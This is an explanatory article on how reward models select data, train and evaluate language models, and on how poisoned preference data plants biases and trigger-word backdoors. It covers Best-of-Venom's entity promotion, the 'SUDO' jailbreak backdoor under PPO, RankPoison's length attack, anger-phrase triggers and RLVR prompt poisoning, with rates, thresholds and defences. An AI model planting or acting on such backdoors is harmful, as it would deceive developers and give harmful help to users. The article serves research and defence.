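Meta also had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The testers looked for unusual prompts, but they used recognizable tactics, such as hiding a harmful request inside a story. The decline is therefore little evidence of how the model would respond to an arbitrary trigger word.

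### How developers divided the jobs in 2025 and 2026

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an ordinary program scores the model's output. The program might check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program gives the same output the same score every time, using almost no compute, and developers can see exactly what it rewards. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still use learned reward models for it.

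One scorer can still serve several purposes when rewards are verifiable. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a weather-reporting system, used a verifier to select answers for fine-tuning and then ran reinforcement learning on verifiable questions. The team considered only attempts with full marks for fine-tuning, and 55% of the 27-billion-parameter model's attempts both earned full marks and used the required tool. The team kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. These rules also bias the training data, but readers can see what they favor.

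GRPO also selects data to some extent, even if nobody filters the prompts beforehand. As *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out, the policy learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers are right or all are wrong, because GRPO learns from differences in score within the group. A biased reward model could create such a difference between equally good answers. If one of eight equally good answers contained a made-up quotation, the bonus for the quotation would lift only that answer above the group's average, and training would favour it.

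A verifier can also be wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compared sets of tests for code and found that their quality mattered for both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Training against an older collection, TACO, lowered the policy's overall performance on a coding benchmark, while training against the paper's new tests raised it. A faulty program can pass weak tests during selection, and the same fault can then be rewarded during training. Accurate tests don't rule out backdoors either, because attackers can plant them even when training uses verifiable rewards.

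For open-ended tasks, several developers have replaced the single-number reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons in writing about the answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA cites earlier work in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar data better than Bradley-Terry models, which should make them harder to exploit. The training data included HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and a subset of the human votes from a chatbot comparison site.

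NVIDIA then used a similar recipe for other policies. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it kept the same starting model and preference data, and adjusted the rewards to encourage shorter answers without lowering their quality. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added newer human comparisons and used the reward model throughout a stage of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences. Software tasks also had a separate stage, in which tests supplied the reward. Poisoned pairs in the shared preference data could therefore affect several policies, even if each had its own reward model.

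Some developers build the reward model from the model they are training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that the team fine-tuned from its own supervised model and used to compare answers with a fixed reference. Rule-based programs graded logic, code and instruction-following, and model-based verifiers graded science and mathematics.

PPO can go badly when the reward model and the policy have different origins, which is a practical reason to use a reward model related to the policy. Best-of-16 selection was less sensitive to this difference in the *RewardBench 2* experiments. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. A reward model that selects well may therefore still be a poor choice for PPO, and a related one that works better in PPO is less independent as an evaluator.

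*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) went further and dropped separate scalar reward models. Rule-based checks or tests provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is very robust and needs few human annotations. But a judge that shares all its weights with the policy may also share its mistakes, and with fewer human labels, each poisoned label could have more influence.

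DeepSeek used this process to train more than ten specialist models, then trained the final model to match their output probabilities on text the final model had generated. This last stage doesn't require a reward model, but the final model could still pick up a habit that a specialist had learned from a biased reward.

Learned judges also continue to select training data, sometimes with a test as a second filter. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a reward model chose among candidate actions at each step of a software task, and the team kept the attempt only if it passed the final check. That check would remove attempts in which the reward model's bias broke the code, but not those in which it favoured one library when several would work.

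*Olmo 3* (2025) combined pairs that a GPT model had judged with pairs that a simple rule had labelled according to which model wrote each answer. Both sources had a length bias before filtering. Counting words exposed this bias, which comparing the sources with each other would not have done.

Some of the clearest separation between jobs is in evaluation. DeepSeek tested its models on formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. In one setup, the model filtered its own informal solutions and used those it kept to guide its formal proofs. A strict external checker then decided which proofs were correct, so a bias in the model's filtering could waste effort but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

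Open-ended writing has no such checker. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used one reward model to supply the reward and trained a separate one only to track progress. The evaluation model agreed closely with human ratings on an in-house test set. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise used GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, only for evaluation. The judge that supplied the training reward was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in some runs and GPT-OSS-20B in others. The evaluator is more likely to share biases with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, so an improvement in the runs with the Qwen judge is stronger evidence of real progress.

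## Best-of-Venom: poisoned preferences that rejection sampling amplifies

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted biases, which nobody is known to have done to Llama 2-Chat. They added poisoned comparisons to two public preference datasets, trained reward models on the result and used them to select a policy's fine-tuning data over three rounds. The experiment covers only selection, the first of the three jobs, because it didn't use PPO or use the reward models to grade the finished policies.

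The attacker in this experiment wants a language model to mention a particular name often and to speak well or badly of it. A marketing team, for example, might want praise for its own product or criticism of a competitor's. The attacker can add preference pairs to a dataset but can't control how developers use it. The bias is always active and needs no trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They ran a favourable and a hostile attack for each target on both datasets, 24 attacks in all.

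### How the poison entered the training data

One dataset was HH-RLHF, which contains conversations from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two replies. The experiment used about 44,000 of its helpfulness pairs. The other dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), has about 349,000 pairs of answers from Reddit, where users' votes determine which answer is preferred.

To produce poisoned answers, the researchers had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite human-preferred answers to mention the target with the intended attitude. Some of the new pairs ranked such an answer above one that people had rejected. Others ranked an answer that mentioned the target with the wrong attitude as the worse of the two. Without this second kind of pair, the reward model learned to reward any mention of the target. On HH-RLHF, it scored a mention with the wrong attitude above the original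 preferred answer more than 99% of the time. Adding those pairs reduced this to about 21%.

The attacker added 2,000 poisoned pairs to HH-RLHF (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to SHP (1%). With half as many poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF, the reward model still had a strong preference for the target's name, but it became much worse at distinguishing praise from criticism. A smaller reward model was harder to poison with hostile mentions than the larger one on HH-RLHF, and about as easy on SHP.

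The poison also reached the policy directly, because the researchers followed the common practice of fine-tuning the policy on the preferred answers from the same dataset before any selection began. They added poisoned answers equal to 2.3% of the original fine-tuning examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. As a result, the policy already mentioned the target entity in a small share of its answers, which selection could then amplify.

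The reward model and the policy both came from FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy 11 billion.

### Why clean accuracy gave no warning

A developer who tested the poisoned reward models in the usual way would have found nothing wrong. The researchers compared clean accuracy with how often the reward model preferred a poisoned answer to the original answer people had preferred. The figures for poisoned models are averages over the six targets and both attitudes.

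| Dataset | Reward model | Clean accuracy | Prefers the poisoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Clean | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Poisoned | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| SHP | Clean | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| SHP | Poisoned | 72.7% | 89.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed because ordinary test pairs rarely mention the target, so the planted bonus rarely affects which answer scores higher. The second measure rose sharply, even though the training data never compared a poisoned answer with an original preferred one. The reward model had learned to give a large bonus for the target's name from easier comparisons with rejected answers.

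Poisoning had a smaller effect on SHP than the final figure suggests, because the clean SHP model already preferred the poisoned answers in 65% of pairs. This may be because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than many Reddit users. Poisoning added 25 percentage points on SHP and 66 on HH-RLHF.

Testing the reward model on a random part of the contaminated dataset would not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned pairs in the test set would carry the attacker's labels, and the reward model would be counted as correct when it agreed with them. On HH-RLHF, its measured accuracy would rise slightly, from 71.8% to about 72.3%.

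Automatic filters would also be less effective, because the poisoned answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. A person might do better, for example by noticing that one poisoned answer about preventing facial wrinkles ends by praising Coca Cola for preventing thirst. A reviewer who read 100 random pairs from each poisoned dataset would see about four poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF but only about one in SHP, which could easily pass for an odd Reddit post.

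The surest test would compare answers with and without the target's name. The developer would have to guess that name, but a similar one might be enough. When the researchers replaced each target with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned reward models still scored the altered answers higher in 64% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 75% on SHP. A developer who tested a range of well-known brands and political groups might therefore notice something strange on HH-RLHF, but the 75% on SHP would be hard to distinguish from the clean model's existing tendency to score PaLM 2's answers higher.

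*SAFER* (2025) reports a similar gap between a general score and a targeted weakness. It chose which preference labels to flip using a tool that separates a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of the labels substantially reduced the reward model's performance on safety but largely preserved it on ordinary chat. Developers can catch that attack by reporting safety separately, because safety is a standard test category, whereas no standard benchmark has a category for Coca Cola.

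### Three rounds of selection

In each round of rejection sampling, the poisoned reward model ranked 32 answers to every training prompt. To track the bias, the researchers took the top-ranked of 32 answers to each test prompt and used PaLM 2 to classify whether it mentioned the target positively, negatively or neutrally. Answers sampled without this selection probably mentioned the targets less often.

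These eight attacks show the range of outcomes. The first column of percentages shows how often the reward model preferred poisoned answers to the original preferred ones, and the others show the share of top-ranked answers that mentioned the target with the intended attitude.

| Attack | Reward model's preference | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Coca Cola, favourable | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
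| HH-RLHF, Planned Parenthood, hostile | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Coca Cola, hostile | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, hostile | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SHP, Pfizer, favourable | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| SHP, refugees, favourable | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| SHP, Coca Cola, favourable | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
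| SHP, Shell, hostile | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Best-of-Venom counts an attack as successful if its share of mentions tended to rise and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. All six favourable attacks on HH-RLHF ended above 99%. On SHP, three favourable attacks passed 95%, and a fourth, for Shell, reached 93.4%, or 95.2% including neutral and hostile mentions.

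Hostile mentions were harder to plant than favourable ones. Eleven of the 12 favourable attacks succeeded, compared with seven of the 12 hostile ones. Averaged over the six targets on HH-RLHF, favourable mentions rose from 10% after SFT to 57%, 95% and almost 100% in the three rounds, while hostile ones rose from 1% to 5%, 16% and 33%. In the hostile attacks, the policy also more often mentioned the target without the intended sentiment. After three rounds of the hostile Planned Parenthood attack on HH-RLHF, 99.8% of top-ranked answers mentioned the organisation, but only 75.2% were hostile.

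On HH-RLHF, part of the reason may be the reward model. One trained on clean data preferred hostile poisoned answers to the originals in only 14% of pairs, compared with 31% for favourable ones, so hostile poisoning had a stronger existing preference to reverse. This doesn't explain SHP, where the poisoned reward models preferred hostile answers nearly as often as favourable ones (88.5% against 91.2%). There, the share of answers that already contained the intended mention after SFT looks more important. Among top-ranked answers, that share averaged 6% for hostile mentions and 19% for favourable ones.

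The figures for hostile attacks on HH-RLHF are also the least certain. In a manual check, PaLM 2's sentiment labels were correct about 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for hostile attacks on that dataset.

### Two thresholds and an exception

Baumgärtner and colleagues report one threshold for the reward model's preference and another for the policy's starting share of mentions.

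The threshold for the reward model is preferring poisoned answers over the original preferred ones 82.8% of the time. Only the hostile Coca Cola attack on HH-RLHF succeeded below it. In that attack, the reward model preferred the poisoned answers 71.4% of the time, yet hostile mentions reached 11.2% in the third round, barely above the 10% needed for success. They were still rising quickly, and the researchers suggest that weak poisoning might succeed more often with more rounds.

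A reward model's strong preference for the poisoned mentions didn't guarantee that an attack would succeed. Of the twenty attacks that met the threshold, three failed, all on SHP. The favourable Coca Cola attack failed even though its reward model preferred the mention in 94.0% of test pairs. Reliably selecting mentions should have multiplied their starting share of 3.2% many times over. The attack may have failed because the reward model scored the policy's own attempts lower than the polished mentions PaLM 2 wrote for the test pairs.

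For the fine-tuned policy, the threshold is a 5.3% share of intended mentions. All 12 attacks that began above it succeeded, but so did six that began below it, including the favourable attack for refugees on HH-RLHF, where the share rose from 3.1% to 99.7%.

The researchers also infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a clean policy that already mentioned the target more than 5.3% of the time. They didn't test this, since every attack poisoned both the reward model and the policy's fine-tuning data. The 5.3% figure matches their results for top-ranked answers, so it appears to include the effect of one best-of-32 selection. If the reward model had picked an answer mentioning the target whenever one was available, a 5.3% mention rate among selected answers would correspond to a rate of only about 0.17% among individual answers.

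Both thresholds come from the same 24 attacks on one policy and would change under a different definition of success, so a developer shouldn't treat either as a safe limit.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives another example of models that learned a preference without often acting on it. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF training data. Afterwards, a Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of poisoned pairs, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%. On new prompts, the Pythia model produced the attacker's intended output only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model only 7%. The paper suggests that DPO can raise one answer's probability relative to another's without making that answer likely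 overall.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the whole procedure, with poisoned pairs and several rounds of best-of-N, on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Other experiments have tested parts of it on models newer than FLAN-T5.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (*PoisonBench*, 2024) poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and trained 21 language models on it with DPO. The attack aimed to make a model mention one of four names when the prompt contained a trigger sentence. The earlier fine-tuning data was clean. Mentions rose by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by only 6. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. These results suggest that an attack that works on one model or name may fail on another, which is a reason for caution about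 FLAN-T5's near-perfect success rates.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, came closer to the best-of-N procedure, but their bias began in the policy and the preference labels were not poisoned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write good answers that contained a bias and poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked samples from this policy for quality, and a reward model trained on the rankings learned to favour the bias as well. In the main experiment, the bias was the word "AI", which appeared in 20% of single answers and 60% of those the reward model picked as the best of 16. Best-of-N also amplified the promotion of Coca-Cola, Tesla and Nike, and six other biases, including sexism and a drive for self-preservation.

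Hahm and colleagues also tested whether biased preferences could affect a policy with no planted bias. They used the biased comparisons to train reward models for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, then trained both policies with PPO. By the time each policy reached its best win rate, use of "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama. Biased preference data can therefore change a policy even when its fine-tuning data isn't poisoned. However, the increases were much smaller than in the successful FLAN-T5 attacks, and both policies already used the word fairly often.

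When the researchers mixed their comparisons into HH-RLHF, best-of-N began to amplify the bias once 5% of the pairs had a biased preferred response and an unbiased rejected one. This is similar to the amount of poisoned data in *Best-of-Venom*.

### A clean reward model as a defence

Because the poisoned answers were hard to detect, Baumgärtner and colleagues considered separating the data sources. If the reward model and the policy's fine-tuning data came from different sources, and only the fine-tuning data were poisoned, the reward model would not have been trained to favor the poisoned answers. They approximated this by using a clean reward model to re-rank answers from the fully poisoned policies.

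The clean reward model picked few answers with the intended mention, such as praise for Coca Cola, after SFT or after the first round, while the poisoned reward model picked many more from the same candidates. The clean model picked such answers often only once most of the candidates contained the mention, because the best of 32 answers will probably praise Coca Cola if nearly all of them do.

The researchers never fine-tuned the policy on the clean reward model's choices. In the later rounds, the clean model re-ranked answers from a policy that the poisoned reward model had already shaped. A team that used a clean reward model from the start would train on its selections and might never reach a point where most answers contained the mention. The re-ranking after SFT is the most realistic part of the test, because the poisoned reward model had not yet influenced the policy. But it covers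 only one selection, so how well the defence works over repeated rounds remains unknown.

The defence also depends on how a clean reward model scores the poisoned answers. It usually scored them below the original answers on HH-RLHF but above them on SHP, so training a reward model on data from an independent source doesn't guarantee that it will give the attacker's answers low scores.

A clean reward model can even amplify a bias that it penalizes. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that had scored well on a standard benchmark. When two answers had similar content, all four tended to score the one without "AI" higher. But the share of selected answers containing "AI" grew as N increased, because the policy's better answers were the ones with the word. An attacker could exploit this by putting product mentions into unusually helpful fine-tuning examples. A clean reward model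 would then select answers with those mentions for their quality. In a separate test, where biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, best-of-N didn't amplify the bias.

In the same study, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, was slow to curb the bias. The bias spread as quickly in the second and third iterations as in the first. Its spread slowed in the fourth and much more in the fifth, once the new comparisons contained many pairs in which both answers had the bias. The policy's quality also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration.

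Separate sources offer less protection if the attacker can reach both. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested trigger-based attacks on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. With PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or the reward model alone left the attack's success rate near zero, even when attackers had flipped 5% of the reward model's preference pairs. Poisoning both made the attack succeed in every model except the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B. A team that tested each dataset separately could wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

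Those combined attacks used the same trigger in both datasets. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different triggers on Llama-3, neither had much effect after PPO. Separation is therefore most useful when no single attacker can reach both sources. It helps much less with DPO, where poisoning 2% of the preference pairs produced a 100% attack success rate in Qwen3 1.7B even with clean fine-tuning data.

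### How a shared evaluator might have graded the policies

Baumgärtner and colleagues measured their attacks by counting mentions of the target entity. They didn't use the poisoned reward models to compare the policies before and after training, so the experiment doesn't directly test evaluation. But the reward did rise during training, so a team that used the average reward as its final grade would probably have seen steady improvement while praise for Coca Cola spread to almost every answer.

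People would easily notice the strongest attacks. The researchers describe some as over-aggressive because the policy mentioned the target even when the prompt was unrelated. A tester could miss a weaker result, such as the hostile comments about refugees in 16% of top-ranked answers on SHP. An attacker might also try to limit the mentions to relevant prompts, an approach the researchers left for future work.

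Hahm and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to rank the answers for the preference data and to compare the trained policies with the original. With both DPO and best-of-N, the trained policies' win rate rose whenever the share of biased answers rose. This happened because the answers that contained the word "AI" were better in other ways. GPT-4.1 did not generally favor the word, and it preferred the version without it in 79% of closely matched pairs. In the quotation example, by contrast, an unbiased evaluator would have measured a loss. If a bias comes with a large enough improvement in ordinary quality, even an unbiased evaluator can give the policy a higher overall grade.

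The Qwen model in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also improved on a benchmark that nobody had tampered with. Its helpfulness win score rose by 18 percentage points after DPO on the poisoned data.

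## Trigger-word backdoors in reward models used for PPO

The strongest attacks in *Best-of-Venom* were easy to notice, but a backdoor stays hidden until a prompt contains its trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor in a reward model and then used that model to train policies with PPO.

### A secret word that reverses the reward

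The attacker in this experiment is one of the annotators. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the same person wrote a prompt and ranked the two answers to it, so a hostile annotator could write a harmful request, add a secret word such as "SUDO" and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the trained policy to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply with any that contain the secret word. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not expose the attack, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

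Rando and Tramèr simulated this annotator by adding the word to a random share of the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and swapping their labels. They built reward models and policies from the pretrained 7B and 13B Llama 2 models. The table shows how often each reward model scored the safer answer higher on about 2,200 test pairs, with and without the trigger in the prompt.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
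|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within two points of its original level when the attacker controlled 10% of the data. With the trigger, 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%) were enough to push accuracy below the 50% expected by chance. At 5% poisoning, the trigger reversed almost all of the smaller model's judgements, lowering its accuracy from 74.4% to near the 25.6% that a complete reversal would give. Six other triggers, including a single character, worked about as well.

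The policies were much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the answer could change the score. In policies of both sizes, the backdoor appeared when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned and became stronger at 10%. One sample prompt asked whether to run over a person blocking the car. With the trigger, the 13-billion-parameter policy trained at 4% poisoning replied "Sorry, what was that?", while the one trained at 5% said yes.

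An attacker would therefore need about 2,100 poisoned comparisons to corrupt the policy, ten times as many as to corrupt the reward model. A successful attack also worked on harmful topics absent from the policy's training. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data didn't produce such a general backdoor.

### Why PPO lost the weaker poison

During PPO, the policy writes the answers instead of the attacker, so the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy produces one. Whether the policy learns the backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears in its prompts and how much extra reward a harmful answer earns. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's training prompts for PPO, so the poisoning rate affected both.

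Accuracy doesn't measure how much extra reward the harmful answers get. An accuracy of 42.5% means that the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in 57.5% of the triggered pairs, but the gaps could have been small. Rando and Tramèr found that the gaps in favour of harmful answers widened as the poisoning rate rose.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why a reward model that wrongly scores harmful answers above refusals produces a working backdoor only if the gap is large enough. Suppose a policy complies with 1% of triggered harmful requests before PPO, and β is 0.2. If a harmful answer earns 0.2 points more than a refusal, training multiplies the odds of complying by e, and the policy then complies with 2.7% of the requests. If it earns 1 point more, training multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the policy complies with 60%.

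The attack also worked better when the trigger appeared more often during PPO training. With 3% poisoning, one pass of PPO over the prompts failed to plant the backdoor, but two passes succeeded. That backdoor was still weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%, even though the policy had been trained on the trigger more often. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate probably matters more than how many times the trigger appears in training. An attack limited to prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but the backdoor spread little to other harmful topics.

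They suggest that PPO is also resistant because RLHF already has to work despite frequent disagreement among annotators, so a few hostile labels may do little more damage than ordinary mistakes.

There is not yet a theoretical way to calculate how much poison will survive. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping one label shifts the gradient of its training loss by the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. This makes the effect on the reward model's training fairly easy to analyse. The effect on the policy is harder to predict because it may also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy. Yang and colleagues note this as a limit of their theory and did not measure it.

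The policy's earlier fine-tuning may also matter. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned examples in that fine-tuning, though they state that the attack also works when they are left out of it. However, the reward-model attacks in *Sequential Data Poisoning* failed after PPO when the fine-tuning data was clean.

The attack depended on reusing the prompts. If a developer took the PPO prompts from a source the attacker couldn't reach, the policy would probably never encounter the trigger during training, so the reward model's reversed scores would not affect it.

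### What different judges would report

Suppose a developer evaluates a successfully backdoored policy with either the poisoned reward model or a clean one.

| Test prompt | Policy's answer | Poisoned reward model | Clean reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without the trigger | Safe | Approves | Approves |
| Harmful request with the trigger | Harmful | Approves | Objects |

Rando and Tramèr scored the final policy with only the clean reward model. It is still fairly safe to infer that the poisoned model would score that policy highly. With 5% poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in 72% of triggered test pairs, and PPO had trained the policy to raise that model's scores.

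On prompts without the trigger, the average score from the clean reward model held steady as poisoning increased. Evaluating with an independent reward model instead of the shared one would therefore not have detected the backdoor on an ordinary test set without the trigger.

An independent judge helps only if some of the test prompts contain the trigger. A random sample of 224 prompts from a dataset with 5% poisoning would include about 11 that do. The poisoned reward model would give the answers to those prompts high scores, while a clean one would give them low scores. The clean model's average score would fall only slightly, but a person who read the worst answers would see the same odd word in all their prompts. New prompts from an outside source would almost certainly not contain the word, although they are usually the better test.

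Removing the trigger before scoring could also make the poisoned reward model useful again. Its accuracy without the trigger was normal, so it would probably give a harmful answer a low score once the trigger word was gone from the prompt. A developer who didn't know the word could paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the reward model. The policy would still have to receive a prompt with the trigger, because otherwise there would be no harmful answer to score.

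A harmlessness score can miss other faults too. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies trained at 10% poisoning answered dangerous questions that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. A helpfulness test would have caught these harmless but useless answers. It would not have pointed to poisoning, because the policies trained on clean data also gave answers such as "Sorry, what?"

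### Longer answers from altered labels

An unusual word that appears in hundreds of prompts is easy to find once someone looks for it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier attacks for this in *RLHFPoison* and add that annotators can often only rank answers. Their attack, RankPoison, changes only the preference labels. Its main version needs no trigger and aims to make the policy's answers longer, which costs users more because many providers charge by the token (a short piece of text).

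Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. They flipped 5% of the labels, choosing those with a large effect on length and a small effect on safety. This selection assumes the attacker can see the whole dataset, which is more access than one annotator would normally have. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

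| Measurement | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Average score from a clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Answers that a separate classifier flagged as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

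The simplest way to catch RankPoison is to measure the length of the policy's answers, which rose by 36%. Accuracy fell by only one point. The clean reward model scored the poisoned policy slightly higher than the clean policy, so a developer relying on that independent model would have seen an improvement. The harmfulness classifier gave some warning, but a developer would probably not have guessed from its result that the attack targeted length.

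Testing the reward model itself for a length bias could also have been misleading. The poisoned model scored the longer answer higher in almost exactly half of the test pairs, which looks neutral, but the clean model had scored the shorter answer higher in 58% of them. Removing this bias toward shorter answers was enough to make the policy's answers much longer.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how its policy behaves. The random flips left accuracy unchanged but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. In another run, Wang and colleagues chose the labels with a harmfulness classifier instead of a clean reward model. The resulting reward model was less accurate, at 65.4%, but its policy gave fewer harmful answers (8.3%) than the policy from the main attack.

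Wang and colleagues also tried a version with a trigger, in which they flipped labels only for questions that began with "How". Answers to those questions averaged 81 tokens, compared with 65 from the clean policy. The attack also affected other questions, where the average length rose from 62 tokens to 71 and the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. An ordinary safety test could therefore have shown a problem without using the trigger.

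"How" is also so common that most test sets would contain it, but testers would have to know to score the questions containing it separately. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71% to 60% on those questions and stayed at about 70% on all the others, so the overall average would show only a small drop.

Removing suspicious examples was a poor defence. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss and retrained, the average answer length fell from 86 to 77 tokens, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, longer PPO training made the policy more vulnerable.

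### Triggers with many possible wordings

A trigger can also be a type of language instead of a particular word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that activates when a violent request comes with an expression of anger. They used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry phrases and selected a varied set for the poisoned data, so that the policy would respond to anger in general. Most of their experiments used DPO, but they also tested PPO on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

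The figures below show how often the policies trained with PPO gave harmful answers to violent requests with angry phrases that were not in the training data.

| Policy | Comparisons poisoned | Fixed word as the trigger in training | Varied angry phrases in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 46.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 43.7% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 49.4% | 75.4% |

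The backdoor can't account for all of this harm, because the same policies also gave harmful answers to 22% to 25% of normal prompts. The advantage of the varied phrases over the fixed word is better evidence that the policies had learned to react to anger.

These experiments also show that 5% is not a general threshold for PPO. When Dutta and colleagues used the fixed word "SUDO" in both training and testing, 1% poisoning was enough to produce harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests. Their attack covered a narrower range of requests than Rando and Tramèr's, and the two studies used different models and judges, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

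A broad trigger is harder to find in the training data. Adding "SUDO" to the prompts raised their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 59%, compared with 2.7% for the angry phrases. But a tester is also more likely to set off a broad trigger by chance, since they might well write a violent request in the voice of an angry user but are unlikely to type a secret code. An independent judge could then object to the harmful answer.

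The developer still has to think of testing anger as a trigger. GPT-5.2 found more of the poisoned examples in the data, with fewer false alarms, when Dutta and colleagues told it what kind of trigger to expect.

### Backdoors without a reward model

Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers removes the preference data that these attacks corrupt, but an attacker can still poison the training prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during GRPO training with verifiable rewards without changing the checking program.

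The attack added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or coding. Each combined a problem with a harmful request, and its instructions led the policy to stop without solving the problem if it refused the request. A response that complied and then solved the problem earned the reward, while a refusal earned nothing. The program that gave the reward only had to check the solution, and it did so correctly throughout.

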